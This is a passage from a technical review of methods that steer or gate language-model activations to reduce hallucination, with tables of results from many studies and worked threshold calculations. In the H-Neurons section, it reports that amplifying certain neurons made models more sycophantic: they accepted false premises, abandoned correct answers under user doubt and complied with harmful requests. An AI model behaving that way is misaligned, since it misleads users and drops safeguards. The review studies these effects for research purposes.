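### Removing a subspace

Liu and colleagues also tried projecting out the difference of means from the same sublayers, but this did not reduce hallucination in any of the three models they tested. A likely reason is that hallucination does not correspond to a single direction. When they measured how the activations behind hallucinated answers differed from the average for correct ones, the leading direction accounted for only 45 to 69 per cent of the variation. Covering 90 per cent took an average of 8 to 32 directions per sublayer, depending on the model.

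A projection can remove several directions at once. If it removes the first two axes of a three-dimensional space, the vector (3, 4, 2) becomes (0, 0, 2). In *Fighting Hallucinations with Counterfactuals*, Dastmalchi, An and colleagues (2026) use this approach in a method called CIPHER. They first had GPT-3.5 add plausible but false objects to the captions of 5,000 photographs. An image generator then partly noised each photograph and reconstructed it to fit the false caption, for instance by adding a bunch of grapes. They made five versions of each photograph, for a total of 25,000 edited images.

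The vision-language model processed each original and edited image together with the true caption. Dastmalchi and colleagues averaged the hidden states over the caption and the five versions, then subtracted the average for the original. Singular value decomposition, a standard way to find the main directions in a set of vectors, reduced the 5,000 differences to a few directions per layer. If the columns of *V* are these directions, the model's hidden state at each step becomes

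$$h' = h - VV^\top h$$

They applied this in layers 16 to 32, removing 8 directions from LLaVA-1.5, 64 from MiniGPT-4 and 32 from mPLUG-Owl2. The table compares captions with and without the projection. Both conditions use beam search, which develops several candidate texts in parallel. BLEU measures overlap with reference captions, and higher is better.

| Model | Captions with an invented object | BLEU |
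|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5 | 19.5% → 13.1% | 15.99 → 15.82 |
| MiniGPT-4 | 30.1% → 18.5% | 15.35 → 15.10 |
| mPLUG-Owl2 | 20.3% → 13.6% | 15.43 → 16.25 |

The edited photographs seem to explain only part of these gains. Nullu, an earlier projection method that alters the text instead of the image, had already lowered the rates to 15.2, 21.4 and 15.6 per cent. The captions were at most 64 tokens long, which limits how many errors they could contain. Neither score shows whether the models simply mentioned fewer objects.

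### Deciding when and how much to intervene

The interventions above apply the same operation to every input. Da Silva and colleagues found that this kind of fixed steering is unreliable across models. *Decodable but Not Corrected by Fixed Residual-Stream Linear Steering* (2026) lists further failures, including concepts that steering could not change at any layer. Gated versions can limit the damage from a bad direction by leaving some activations unchanged, but they do not make the direction useful.

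Hedström and colleagues' method, MERA (Mechanistic Error Reduction with Abstention), sets the strength from a probe that predicts how wrong the model's answer will be. It makes the smallest change that brings the predicted error down to a threshold τ. For a linear probe with weights *w*, the result is

$$h' = h - \frac{\max(0,\; w^\top h - \tau)}{\lVert w \rVert^2}\,w$$

Suppose *w* = (0.2, 0) and τ = 0.2. For *h* = (3, 4), the predicted error is 0.6, and the formula changes the vector to (1, 4), which has a predicted error of 0.2. For *h* = (0.5, 4), the predicted error is 0.1, which is below τ, so the vector stays the same. The formula is the cap from the earlier table, with the probe's weights as the direction.

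A low predicted error doesn't guarantee a correct answer, so Hedström and colleagues test several thresholds on labelled questions that the probe has not seen. With *K* thresholds and *N* questions, they accept one only if it improves accuracy by more than

$$\sqrt{\frac{\log(2K/\delta)}{2N}}$$

where δ, set to 0.01 in their experiments, is the accepted risk of a false conclusion. With ten thresholds and 1,000 questions, accuracy would have to rise by more than 6.2 percentage points. With 250 questions, the figure is 12.3. If no threshold qualifies, MERA leaves the model unchanged. The "abstention" in its name therefore means declining to steer, not declining to answer.

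This safeguard will reject small real improvements unless the calibration set is large. Its guarantee covers only the measure used for calibration, and only new questions that resemble the calibration questions. Hedström and colleagues report that MERA outperforms existing methods on tasks with a known set of possible answers. *Dynamically Scaled Activation Steering* (2025), which proposes a rival method, tested MERA on reducing toxic language. MERA did better than Inference-Time Intervention in every case, but in most settings it reduced the model's general knowledge more than the rival did for the same reduction in toxicity.

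Zhuang and colleagues use a gate that responds to entropy. They ran the model on 50 text prompts without an image and took the five main directions in its final hidden states as a "language-prior" subspace. If $h_p$ is the part of *h* in that subspace and *H* is the entropy of the next token, the corrected state is

$$h' = h - \alpha \,\tanh(\lambda H)\,\big(1 - \cos(h, h_p)\big)\,h_p$$

If the subspace in the two-number example is the first axis, then $h_p$ = (3, 0) and the cosine is 3/5. With α = 1 and an entropy factor of 0.5, the method subtracts 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.2 times $h_p$, leaving (2.4, 4).

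The cosine between a vector and its own projection is only the share of the vector's length that lies in the subspace, so it doesn't measure whether the image agrees with the text, although Zhuang and colleagues interpret a low cosine as a conflict between the image and what the model expects from language. Using the cosine does keep the correction small, at no more than a quarter of α times the length of *h*. The same α therefore moves a state much less than it does in VCD, which helps to explain why only 402 of the 3,000 LLaVA states became unusual at a strength of 1, compared with all 3,000 for VCD.

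The method lowered the share of captions with an invented object from 47.4 to 26.2 per cent for LLaVA-1.5-7B and from 33.6 to 26.8 per cent for Qwen3-VL-8B. Without the entropy gate, the rates were 35.4 and 28.8 per cent. On the random part of POPE, removing the gate lowered LLaVA's accuracy from 90.1 to 86.6 per cent, below the unmodified model's 88.9 per cent. The precision and F1 scores imply that without the gate LLaVA recognised only 74 per cent of the objects present, down from 85 per cent. The gate made almost no difference to Qwen's accuracy. The method took 1.05 seconds per question, about half as long as VCD but more than twice as long as ordinary decoding.

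The entropy that controls this gate depends partly on neurons that models acquire in training and that regulate confidence. *Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models* (Stolfo et al., 2024) describes two kinds, both of which adjust the model's confidence without any check on whether the output is true. Entropy neurons act through the final normalisation step to make the whole distribution flatter or sharper, with little effect on how the tokens rank. Token-frequency neurons move the distribution towards or away from the tokens' general frequencies.

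A gate can also control a push towards abstention. *Dr. No* (2026) sets the steering strength from the activity of a few SAE latents associated with abstaining. The threshold is halfway between their average activity on examples where the model should abstain and on those where it should answer. A second setting, a quarter of the distance between the averages, determines how gradually the gate opens. If the averages were 6 and 2, the threshold would be 4 and the second setting 1. With a standard logistic gate that can close completely, an activity of 6 would produce about 88 per cent of the full push and an activity of 2 about 12 per cent.

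*Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* (2026) compares gated and ungated steering towards "unknown" on PopQA, a set of factual questions, at strengths that did equal harm. On errors where the model was uncertain, steering with a probe as the gate raised abstention by 29 percentage points in a LLaMA model, 25 in Qwen and 17 in Gemma, compared with 25, 12 and 15 points without the gate. Probes also transferred better between models than steering directions did. A probe from another model kept 89 to 96 per cent of the above-chance AUROC of the model's own probe, while a steering direction from another model, computed as a difference of means, achieved 30 to 79 per cent of the abstention gain from the model's own direction.

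## Does suppressing what predicts a hallucination reduce hallucinations?

Many of the targets in the previous section were directions or features that differ between false and correct answers. Choosing targets this way assumes that whatever predicts an error also helps cause it. Several studies from 2025 and 2026 tested that assumption on language models, and most found that suppressing a good predictor hardly changed the number of false answers.

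### H-Neurons

In *H-Neurons*, Gao, Chen and colleagues (2025) looked for individual feed-forward neurons whose activity predicts a wrong answer. They asked six open-weight models questions from TriviaQA, randomly sampling ten answers to each question. For each model, they kept 1,000 questions that it answered correctly all ten times and 1,000 that it answered wrongly all ten times.

They then measured how much each neuron contributed to the output of its sublayer. The contribution at token *t* is the length of the vector that the neuron adds, divided by the length of the sublayer's whole output:

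$$c_{j,t} = \frac{\lVert z_{j,t}\,w_j \rVert}{\lVert h_t \rVert}$$

Here $z_{j,t}$ is the activation of neuron *j*, $w_j$ is its fixed vector and $h_t$ is the sublayer's output. A neuron with an activation of 0.5 and a fixed vector of length 4 adds a vector of length 2. If the whole output has length 40, the neuron's score is 2/40 = 0.05. The score ignores direction, so two neurons that push the model towards opposite answers can have the same score.

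Gao and colleagues used GPT-4o to mark the words that stated the answer in each response. They averaged each neuron's contribution over those words, and separately over the rest of the response. They then trained a logistic regression to distinguish the answer words of wrong responses from everything else. A penalty on the sum of the absolute weights drove most weights to zero. They call the neurons that kept a positive weight H-Neurons. In Llama-3.1-8B, the classifier used roughly nine of about 459,000 neurons.

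The table shows how often the classifiers correctly labelled new answers as true or false. The test sets were balanced, so guessing would give 50 per cent. The figures in brackets are for classifiers that used the same number of randomly chosen neurons. A typical question about an invented entity is who makes a medicine that does not exist.

| Model | TriviaQA | Biomedical questions | Invented entities |
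|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 78.4% (61.7%) | 75.5% (59.4%) | 91.1% (80.9%) |
| Mistral-Small-24B | 81.0% (61.1%) | 69.5% (52.8%) | 86.6% (57.4%) |
| Gemma-3-4B | 76.9% (62.0%) | 71.0% (56.0%) | 71.9% (56.9%) |
| Gemma-3-27B | 83.6% (65.2%) | 72.0% (61.8%) | 95.9% (58.2%) |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 70.1% (56.1%) | 66.0% (52.9%) | 43.1% (50.6%) |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 82.7% (68.4%) | 74.3% (66.9%) | 96.7% (69.6%) |

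H-Neurons clearly beat random neurons in all these comparisons except Llama-3.1-8B on invented entities, where H-Neurons did worse than guessing.

To find out what the neurons do, Gao and colleagues multiplied their activations by factors from 0, which silences them, to 3, and measured "over-compliance", a tendency to satisfy the user at the expense of truth or safety. They recorded how often a model accepted a false premise (for example, that cats have feathers), answered from a document containing fabricated information, abandoned a correct answer when the user doubted it, or complied with a harmful request.

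Compliance generally rose with the scaling factor, though not steadily in every model. The average slope was about 3.0 for the three smaller models and 2.4 for the three larger ones. If these slopes are in percentage points per unit of scaling, as seems likely from the plotted rates, silencing the neurons would lower compliance by only 2 or 3 points.

None of these tests measures how often a model gets an ordinary factual question wrong. In the document test, lower compliance can mean more hallucination, because an answer that ignores the document the model was told to use is unfaithful to its source. Context-aware decoding tries to prevent such answers. The body of the paper includes a random-neuron comparison for detection but reports none for the scaling tests.

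Gao and colleagues chose the strength of the sparsity penalty partly by checking that the model still did well on TriviaQA with the selected neurons suppressed. This check helps protect the model's knowledge, but it doesn't show that suppression removes errors. They say that simple suppression or amplification is not enough for effective control, and that reducing hallucination while keeping the model helpful is still a challenge.

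In a blog post, Hugo Nguyen reports reproducing the over-compliance effect in Gemma-3-4B but questions how such tests score replies to harmful requests. The intervention removed disclaimers and moved harmful content earlier in the reply, so a test that cuts replies short can misjudge its effect. Gao and colleagues stopped replies to harmful requests after 256 tokens.

### Other tasks

In *Do Hallucination Neurons Generalize?*, Vaddi and Vaddi (2026) repeated the search on six tasks, using five models of 3 to 8 billion parameters. They trained a classifier on each task and tested it on all six. The average AUROC was 0.783 on the classifier's own task and 0.563 on the others. The last column below is the average over the five other tasks.

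| Training task | Form of answer | AUROC on the same task | AUROC on other tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | Free text | 0.86 | 0.59 |
| Law | Five options | 0.80 | 0.57 |
| Financial sentiment | Three labels | 0.81 | 0.56 |
| Science | Four options | 0.80 | 0.58 |
| Moral judgement | Two labels | 0.85 | 0.57 |
| Code vulnerability | Two labels | 0.59 | 0.51 |

Vaddi and Vaddi conclude that different fields of knowledge involve different hallucination neurons. Differences in answer format may partly explain the failure to transfer. If a model is wrong more often when it labels code "vulnerable" than when it labels it "safe", a classifier could predict errors by detecting which label the model is about to choose, which would be useless in a task with other labels. Gao and colleagues' classifiers lost only 3 to 12 percentage points of accuracy between trivia and biomedical questions.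 Calling a wrong sentiment label a hallucination is also questionable.

Vaddi and Vaddi then scaled the neurons in three of the models, using 200 new questions from each task. Silencing them raised the hallucination rate by 0.19 percentage points (p = 0.316), or about seven extra wrong answers in 3,600. Tripling their activations lowered the rate by 0.06 points. Scaling random neurons also had almost no effect.

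This experiment measures wrong answers directly, unlike the over-compliance tests. But in five of the six tasks, the model has to choose from fixed options, so it cannot avoid an error by abstaining when it lacks the knowledge. If silencing H-Neurons made a model more willing to say that it does not know, these tasks would hardly show it.

### Medical questions and random neurons

Vankadaru, Matthews and colleagues (*Readable but Not Controllable*, 2026) ran a similar test on medical questions. They used three medical models and one general one, each with 7 or 8 billion parameters, and four datasets of exam questions and questions about medical research. Their probes read the neurons of one layer just before the model began its answer. The probes' AUROC was between 0.77 and 0.86, and 500 random neurons from the same layer did almost as well. Neurons selected for their predictive value clearly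 outperformed random ones only in groups of fewer than about 50.

These scores pool the four datasets, which differ greatly in difficulty. Meditron-7B got 74 per cent of questions wrong on one dataset and 5 per cent on another, so a probe can predict errors fairly well just by detecting which dataset a question comes from. The fourth column below estimates how much this could contribute by giving the AUROC of a classifier that assigns every question its dataset's average error rate, calculated from the published counts.

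| Model | Best probe | 500 random neurons | Dataset alone | Probe on MedMCQA only | Probe on MedQA only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BioMistral-7B | 0.81 | 0.81 | 0.72 | 0.72 | 0.66 |
| Meditron-7B | 0.80 | 0.79 | 0.77 | 0.61 | 0.58 |
| PMC-LLaMA-7B | 0.77 | 0.76 | 0.76 | 0.60 | 0.59 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.86 | 0.86 | 0.67 | 0.86 | 0.79 |

For Meditron and PMC-LLaMA, the source of the question accounts for nearly all of the pooled score, and the probes are only slightly better than guessing within either exam dataset. The evidence of real detection is much stronger for Llama-3.1-8B. The result for random neurons has the same problem with question source, since a few hundred of them could easily be enough to distinguish exam questions from questions about research papers.

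Interventions also need random neurons as a control, because disturbing any part of a network changes some answers. Vankadaru and colleagues applied the same changes to selected and random neurons and measured how much the output changed. The effect was 0.012 for the selected neurons and 0.008 for the random ones. The difference was 0.0042, with a 95 per cent interval from −0.0002 to 0.0096, which includes zero. Without the control, the effect of 0.012 might have looked like evidence that the selected neurons matter.

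They also steered along two directions that use the whole layer: the difference of means for wrong and correct answers, and the direction of greatest variation. None of the 16 combinations of model and dataset showed a significant advantage over the controls, and stronger interventions didn't make answers more accurate. Some tests had little chance of finding an effect, because Llama-3.1-8B made so few errors on one dataset that only about 18 would fall in the test portion. Others were large enough to be informative, such as Meditron on MedQA, with about 1,500 errors. Each intervention changed only one layer.

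### Known and unknown entities

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic propose a mechanism for hallucination in Claude 3.5 Haiku. They describe a circuit that makes the model say by default that it can't answer. Features that respond to familiar people and things inhibit this default. A hallucination could then occur when a name is familiar enough to switch off the default but the model doesn't know the fact the user wants.

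In *Do I Know This Entity?* (2025), Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues looked for similar features in Gemma 2 2B. They asked the model about basketball players, films, cities and songs. An entity counted as known if the model got at least two facts about it right, and as unknown if it got them all wrong. They found one SAE latent that was more active for known entities and another for unknown ones. Adding the unknown-entity latent's direction to the residual stream made the model abstain on nearly all questions about unknown entities, while adding the known-entity latent's direction made it invent facts about a player who did not exist.

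These are strong effects, but the added vector was about twice as long as the residual stream itself. Che and Li (2026), in *Does the Model Use the Feature?*, tested whether the latents have the same influence at the values they take on ordinary inputs. They first repeated the published steering on 400 questions about unknown entities, and abstention rose from 33 to 79 per cent. (Simple matching of refusal phrases, as in the original study, would have counted 92 per cent.)

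Without intervention, the unknown-entity latent had a median value of 4.8 and never exceeded 31.7. The published steering raised it to about 118. On another 400 questions about unknown entities, Che and Li therefore set the latent either to a high value within its natural range or to the value steering had produced.

| Intervention | Where it acts | Value of latent | Abstention |
|---|---|---|---|
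| Published steering | From the entity's last token to the end of the prompt | About 118 | 33.0% → 79.0% |
| Natural value | Entity's last token | About 15.5 | 37.0% → 38.5% |
| High value | Entity's last token | About 117 | 37.0% → 49.0% |

The natural value added only 1.5 percentage points, and the 95 per cent interval, from −1.2 to 4.2, includes zero. The published steering had a 46-point effect, but it changed more tokens as well as using a larger value. The last two rows differ only in the value, and the gap between them is 10.5 points, so much of the published effect seems to depend on changing the later tokens too.

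The known-entity latent failed a different test, which used things that have both a common name and a rare one, such as "Battlefield Play4Free" and "BFP4F". Across 500 pairs of names, the model was 11.2 points more accurate with the common name. Copying the whole residual stream at the latent's location from the common-name prompt into the rare-name prompt recovered 10.6 of those points. Copying only the latent's value lowered accuracy by 0.2 points. The information that helped the model was therefore present at that location, but this latent did not carry it.

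### Installation and removal

Che and Li's main test copies a latent's value between two matched questions, such as one about a film the model knows and one about a film it doesn't. "Installation" copies the value from the unknown-film question into the known-film question to see if the model begins to abstain. "Removal" copies the value in the other direction to see if the model stops abstaining on the unknown film. Both values occurred on real inputs, so neither test pushes the latent outside its natural range.

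Each result is a fraction of the natural difference in abstention between the two kinds of question. For installation, the fraction is

$$\frac{A(\text{known entity, unknown value}) - A(\text{known entity})}{A(\text{unknown entity}) - A(\text{known entity})}$$

where *A* is the abstention rate. A result of 1 would mean that copying this one value reproduces the whole difference.

Che and Li also tested difference-of-means directions for known and unknown entities. For comparison, they included 147 latents that other researchers had linked to subject–verb agreement (the choice between "is" and "are"), and measured the difference between the logits of the two verb forms.

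| Target | Model | Installation | Removal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unknown-entity latent | Gemma 2 2B | 0.12 | 0.07 |
| Known-entity latent | Gemma 2 2B | 0.05 | 0.20 |
| Known–unknown direction | Gemma 2 2B | 0.27 | 0.61 |
| Known–unknown direction | Llama 3.1 8B | 0.89 | 0.07 |
| 147 agreement latents | Pythia 70M | 0.95 | 0.95 |

The agreement latents reproduced nearly all of the natural difference in both directions, so the tests can produce high scores. For the two published entity latents, none of the four results was statistically distinguishable from zero. In Gemma, the number of abstentions differed by 41 between the 148 known and 148 unknown entities. Installing the unknown-entity latent's value added a net five abstentions, and removing it took away three.

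The Llama direction is more promising, since installing it by copying a natural value was enough to raise abstention by about 40 percentage points. However, this test uses questions about entities the model knows, so it shows that the direction can make the model abstain, but not that it can identify which answers the model should withhold. Removing the same direction hardly reduced abstention on unknown entities. The pattern was reversed in Gemma, where installing the known–unknown direction had a weak effect and removing it had a stronger one.

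### Detectors that fail as controls

Galeone, Ettorre and colleagues found an even sharper contrast in Gemma 2 2B. A probe separated 50 questions about invented entities from 50 about real ones with an AUROC of 1 (*Perfect Detection, Failed Control*, 2026). Made-up names such as "Norlandia" probably made this easier, although the model's activations also distinguished obscure real entities from common ones.

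Galeone and colleagues then tried to change the model's behaviour using several signals that detect invented entities. One SAE feature was active for 88 per cent of the invented entities and none of the real ones, but when it was amplified up to 50 times, the model refused to answer just as often and gave two fewer correct answers. Silencing the 500 neurons in one layer that best separated invented from real entities had no effect either. The difference-of-means direction detected invented entities perfectly, yet adding it made the model refuse less and fabricate more.

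Galeone and colleagues found one direction that did help. They computed it by subtracting the output vectors of confident opening words such as "The" from those of cautious ones such as "Unfortunately". Adding it in layers 20 to 25 of the model's 26 reduced fabrication on 100 questions from about 70 to about 40 per cent, and the model refused none of 50 questions about real entities.

How this direction was built helps explain why it worked. The model uses the output vector of "Unfortunately" to compute that word's logit, so adding the vector to the residual stream raises the logit directly. Because the addition happens so close to the end of the network, it is nearly the same as changing token scores. It reduces fabrication by making a cautious first word more likely, and it can do this without using the model's own information about whether the entity exists.

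A version turned 15 degrees towards a second vocabulary direction, built from refusal words, worked better. With it, the model refused 73 per cent of the questions in one new set about invented things and 60 per cent in another. It wrongly refused only one of 55 questions about real things.

The directions for detection and refusal were about 83 degrees apart, almost at right angles. Galeone and colleagues warn against using the angle to predict whether steering will work, even though it seems to explain why the detection direction is a poor control. Directions that they built independently were also nearly at right angles for the formatting of computer output, which steering controlled completely.

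Removing many features at once can have a large effect on a model and still increase hallucination. Vicentino (2026), in *Hallucination-Induction, Not Calibration*, studied Qwen3.6-27B. The best single latent distinguished known from unknown entities with an AUROC of 0.81, but steering it did not improve the model's decisions about when to refuse. Removing 200 latents had a much larger effect than removing 200 random ones. However, when a second model checked the answers, wrong answers about known entities had risen from 62 to 77 per cent and correct ones had fallen from 8 per cent to none. Since the unmodified model was right only 8 per cent of the time about entities it supposedly knew, the exact figures may not apply to more ordinary questions.

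Suppressing a feature may also leave the model able to produce the behaviour. In *SAE Interventions are Unreliable*, Cui, Shen and Yang (2026) could often restore a suppressed behaviour by editing the rest of the residual stream while the targeted features stayed near their clamped values.

### Why prediction and control come apart

One explanation is redundancy, meaning that many parts of the network carry the same information. If 500 neurons contribute equally to a push towards answering, silencing ten of them removes only 2 per cent of that push. Vaddi and Vaddi favour this explanation for their result. When they retrained their classifiers with different random seeds, the new set of neurons overlapped only partly with the old one, as one would expect if many neurons can substitute for one another. On average, 47 per cent of the neurons that appeared in at least one of the two sets appeared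 in both.

There is little evidence so far that larger interventions reduce errors, as they should if redundancy were the whole explanation. Silencing 500 neurons did nothing in Gemma, and removing 200 latents made Qwen worse. Vankadaru and colleagues' directions drew on a whole layer and still failed, although a signal repeated across several layers could survive an intervention on one.

A related possibility is self-repair, in which later components change their output to compensate for what a researcher has removed. Che and Li cite earlier studies that found self-repair after edits to attention layers and heads. They suggest it could explain why removing the Llama direction had so little effect, but they did not measure it. Self-repair does not readily explain why installing the two entity latents had weak effects, because installation adds a signal and removes nothing that later layers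 could replace.

A predictor can also accompany errors without causing them. Models store less information about rare things, so a neuron that responds to rare names would predict wrong answers, but silencing it would not supply the missing fact. The pooled medical scores show how easily a probe could learn this kind of correlation. The test with common and rare names gives more direct evidence, because the full residual stream carried the information the model needed and the known-entity latent did not. Correlation without causation seems the most likely explanation for single latents and small groups of neurons, though redundancy could be hiding a small causal role.

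Other papers report that steering does reduce hallucination. Ardoin, Cai and Wunder, in *Where Confabulation Lives*, found directions linked to invented facts about unknown entities and used them to change a model's behaviour with little disruption. *Steering LVLMs via Sparse Autoencoder for Hallucination Mitigation* reports that one direction made vision-language models hallucinate less and an opposing one made them hallucinate more. Yang, Qiu and colleagues, in *Hallucination Reduction with CASAL*, trained the effect of steering into the model's weights, so the model needs no intervention when it runs.

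These results are compatible with the failures, since Che and Li also reproduced a large steering effect before finding that the latent did little at the values it normally takes. Someone who only wants fewer false answers may not care whether the model normally uses the direction. Whether the added abstentions fall on questions the model would have got wrong matters more, and a large steering effect does not establish that.

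Natural values can sometimes control behaviour as well. As a check on their method, Che and Li computed a refusal direction from pairs of prompts that differed only in whether they told Gemma to answer or refuse. Setting the activation along this direction to its average for refusals raised refusals by 29 percentage points on 100 new prompts. The weak results for the entity latents are therefore not due to natural values being generally unable to affect the output. But the refusal direction reflects an instruction to refuse, not a lack of knowledge.

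An intervention's effect can depend heavily on where it acts. Setting the same direction to its average value for answers at one token in one layer reduced refusals by only 6 points, while removing it from every layer and token reduced them by 45 points. Most of the failed attempts to reduce hallucination changed one layer or a small set of neurons. They are good evidence against small edits to whatever best predicts an error, but much weaker evidence against interventions throughout the network.

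## When does a gate silence correct answers?

The number of correct answers a gate withholds depends on its threshold, the quality of its evidence signal, and how often the model is wrong without the gate.

### Choosing a threshold

Kalai and colleagues' rule, to answer only when the chance of being right exceeds *L*/(1 + *L*), also gives the threshold for a gate. If a right answer earns 1 point, an abstention earns 0 and a wrong answer loses *L*, then giving an answer that is right with probability *p* earns on average

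$$p - L(1-p)$$

which is above zero only when *p* exceeds that threshold. At a penalty of 3, an answer with a 70 per cent chance of being right has an expected score of 0.7 − 3 × 0.3 = −0.2, so the gate should withhold it. Yet seven in ten such answers are correct. Even a gate with perfect information about *p* therefore silences many correct answers, and it should, if errors really are three times as bad as a right answer is good.

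Zong, Li and colleagues (2026), in *I-CALM*, also reward abstention. If a right answer earns α, a wrong one loses β and an abstention earns γ, the same reasoning gives a threshold of (β + γ)/(α + β). Their main setting is α = 1, β = 1 and γ = 0.4, which gives a threshold of 0.7.

Telling a model the payoffs does not make it apply the threshold. Zong and colleagues stated the payoffs in GPT-5 mini's prompt and raised the penalty for a wrong answer from 1 to 100, which moves the threshold from 0.7 to above 0.99. The model withheld 48.1 per cent of its wrong answers at the lower penalty and 47.4 per cent at the higher one. When the reward for abstaining was 40, more than the reward for a correct answer, the model still gave about two thirds of the answers it would have got right. Kalai and colleagues also found that frontier models respond too weakly to stated penalties.

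A developer who wants a particular threshold therefore has to apply it outside the model, and the score must match the probability that the answer is correct. When Zong and colleagues asked Llama-3-8B to state its confidence, the stated figure differed from its accuracy by about 50 percentage points on average. A threshold of 0.75 on such a score would not reliably select answers with at least a 75 per cent chance of being right.

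### Risk and coverage

A developer can avoid interpreting the score by checking the results at every possible threshold. This means ranking the answers from strongest to weakest evidence and giving only those above each threshold. Coverage is the share of questions that receive an answer, and risk is the share of those answers that are wrong. Suppose a model answers ten questions, and the answers ranked fourth, seventh, ninth and tenth are wrong.

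| Answers given | Coverage | Risk | Correct answers withheld |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top 3 | 30% | 0% | 3 of 6 |
| Top 6 | 60% | 17% | 1 of 6 |
| Top 8 | 80% | 25% | 0 of 6 |
| All 10 | 100% | 40% | 0 of 6 |

The risk-coverage curve plots risk against coverage. A perfect signal would keep the risk at zero up to 60 per cent coverage, while a useless one would leave it at about 40 per cent at every level of coverage. Removing the confident error in fourth place does the most harm here, because it also means withholding half of the correct answers.

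Changing a gate's threshold trades wrong answers against silenced correct ones, and only a better signal can reduce one without increasing the other. Readers can easily miss this difference when a paper reports only that errors fell.

Abbasi-Yadkori and colleagues (2024), in *Mitigating LLM Hallucinations via Conformal Abstention*, set the threshold so as to guarantee a limit on errors. Their signal is agreement: the model answers a question several times and then judges which of its answers match. To set the threshold, a developer needs *n* questions with known answers. For each candidate threshold, let *k* be the number of these questions that the system would answer wrongly. Conformal risk control, the general technique behind the method, chooses the lowest threshold that satisfies

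$$\frac{k+1}{n+1} \le \alpha$$

where α is the highest acceptable error rate. The extra 1 allows for the possibility that the next question goes wrong. With 999 questions and α = 0.05, the system may answer at most 49 of them wrongly.

The guarantee is that the probability of a wrong answer to a new question, averaged over possible calibration sets, is at most α. It requires the new question to be exchangeable with the calibration questions, which roughly means that they all come from the same source in no particular order. A threshold set on trivia therefore has no guarantee for legal questions. The guarantee also requires that raising the threshold never turns an abstention into a wrong answer, which is true of a simple gate.

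The error rate in the guarantee counts all questions, including those the system declines. A system that answers only one question in ten and gets half of those wrong has an error rate of 5 per cent, so it satisfies α = 0.05. A system that never answers satisfies any α. The method does not limit how many correct answers the system withholds, so with a poor signal the guarantee will still hold, but the system will decline a great many questions. Zong and colleagues describe rules that instead limit the error rate among the answers given, which is closer to what a user would want to know.

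### The same gate on a better model

Suppose a gate blocks 80 per cent of wrong answers and 20 per cent of right ones. The table shows its effect on 1,000 answers from a weak model and 1,000 from a stronger one.

| | 400 answers wrong | 100 answers wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers blocked | 320 | 80 |
| Right answers blocked | 120 | 180 |
| Share of blocked answers that were right | 27% | 69% |
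| Error rate among the remaining answers | 14.3% | 2.7% |

The gate is equally accurate in both columns, but with the stronger model it blocks more right answers than wrong ones. It blocks equal numbers of each when 20 per cent of the model's answers are wrong, and more right answers than wrong ones when the error rate is lower.

Whether this is worthwhile again depends on the penalty *L* for a wrong answer. Blocking a wrong answer saves *L* points and blocking a right one loses 1, so the gate helps the weak model if 320*L* exceeds 120, meaning *L* is above 0.375. It helps the stronger model only if *L* is above 2.25. A developer who upgrades the model and leaves the gate unchanged may make the system less useful, even though the gate's AUROC is as good as before.

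Gates that check every token have a further problem, because a long answer gives them many chances to raise a false alarm. If a gate wrongly fires on 1 per cent of supported tokens, and the alarms are independent, the chance that it fires at least once in a correct text of 200 tokens is

$$1 - 0.99^{200} \approx 0.87$$

Keeping that chance to 5 per cent would require a false-alarm rate of about 0.026 per cent per token, or one in 3,900. Real alarms cluster, since neighbouring tokens have similar activations, so the true figure would be lower than 87 per cent. If all the tokens in a text triggered the alarm together or not at all, it would be only 1 per cent. Developers need to measure false alarms per answer, because the rate per token is a poor guide to the rate per answer. The effect of a false alarm depends on what the gate does when it fires. Obeso and colleagues' probe ended the whole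 answer, and even on short questions this lost more than half of the correct answers. Cutting one sentence instead would leave the rest of a long text intact.

### Amplifying a circuit or reading it

The study of the commit-abstain circuit by Nguyen and colleagues allows a direct comparison between pushing a model towards abstention and using the same components as an evidence signal. It starts from the first-token margin, which is positive when the model favours an answer over a deferral. The test questions came from three benchmarks, and half had no supportable answer. In these questions, KUQ asks about unsolved problems and future events, SQuAD 2.0 supplies a passage that does not contain the answer, and MuSiQue leaves out one of several documents needed to work it out.

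The ten models answered some of the unanswerable questions. Judged by the sign of the margin, they also abstained on an average of 32.0 per cent of the answerable ones. On MuSiQue, Llama-3.1-8B abstained on 74 per cent of the questions it had enough information to answer.

To find the components behind the decision, Nguyen and colleagues multiplied the output of each candidate attention head and feed-forward sublayer by an adjustable dial between 0 and 1. They trained the dials to raise the margin on answerable questions and lower it on unanswerable ones. They then continued training twice, once with pressure to open every dial and once with pressure to close them all. They call a component "abstention-promoting" if its dial stayed closed under pressure to open, and "commitment-promoting" if its dial stayed open under pressure to close.

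These names can be misleading. Training closes the dial of any component that raises the margin more on unanswerable questions than on answerable ones. Nguyen and colleagues give the example of a component that adds about 0.3 to the margin on answerable questions and 1.5 on unanswerable ones. It counts as abstention-promoting, although it pushes the model towards answering in both cases. Tripling its output would add another 3.0 to the margin on unanswerable questions, where the model should abstain.

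An experiment that removed commitment-promoting components supports this caution. Removing them changed 31.7 per cent of all decisions from abstaining to answering, and only 3.4 per cent the other way. The margin's AUROC also fell by an average of 0.17. These components evidently help the models tell the two kinds of question apart, rather than merely pushing them towards answering.

Nguyen and colleagues then tripled the output of each group in turn. Separately, they trained a small neural network to predict whether the question was answerable from each component's contribution to the margin. The accuracy figures for the two amplified conditions and the classifier's rate of unsupported answers can be calculated from the published rates because the test sets are balanced.

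| Method | Unanswerable questions answered | Answerable questions declined | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model's own margin | 29.6% | 32.0% | 69.2% |
| Abstention components × 3 | 19.7% | 41.5% | 69.4% |
| Commitment components × 3 | 41.8% | 21.0% | 68.6% |
| Classifier reading the circuit | 24.5% | 12.7% | 81.4% |

For each error of one kind that amplification removed, it added almost exactly one of the other kind. Even multiplying the abstention components by 1,000 left the rate of unsupported answers within one point of its starting value in seven of the ten models. The network rescales the residual stream before each sublayer, so beyond a certain size only the direction of the amplified output matters, and that direction was not enough to make the model abstain.

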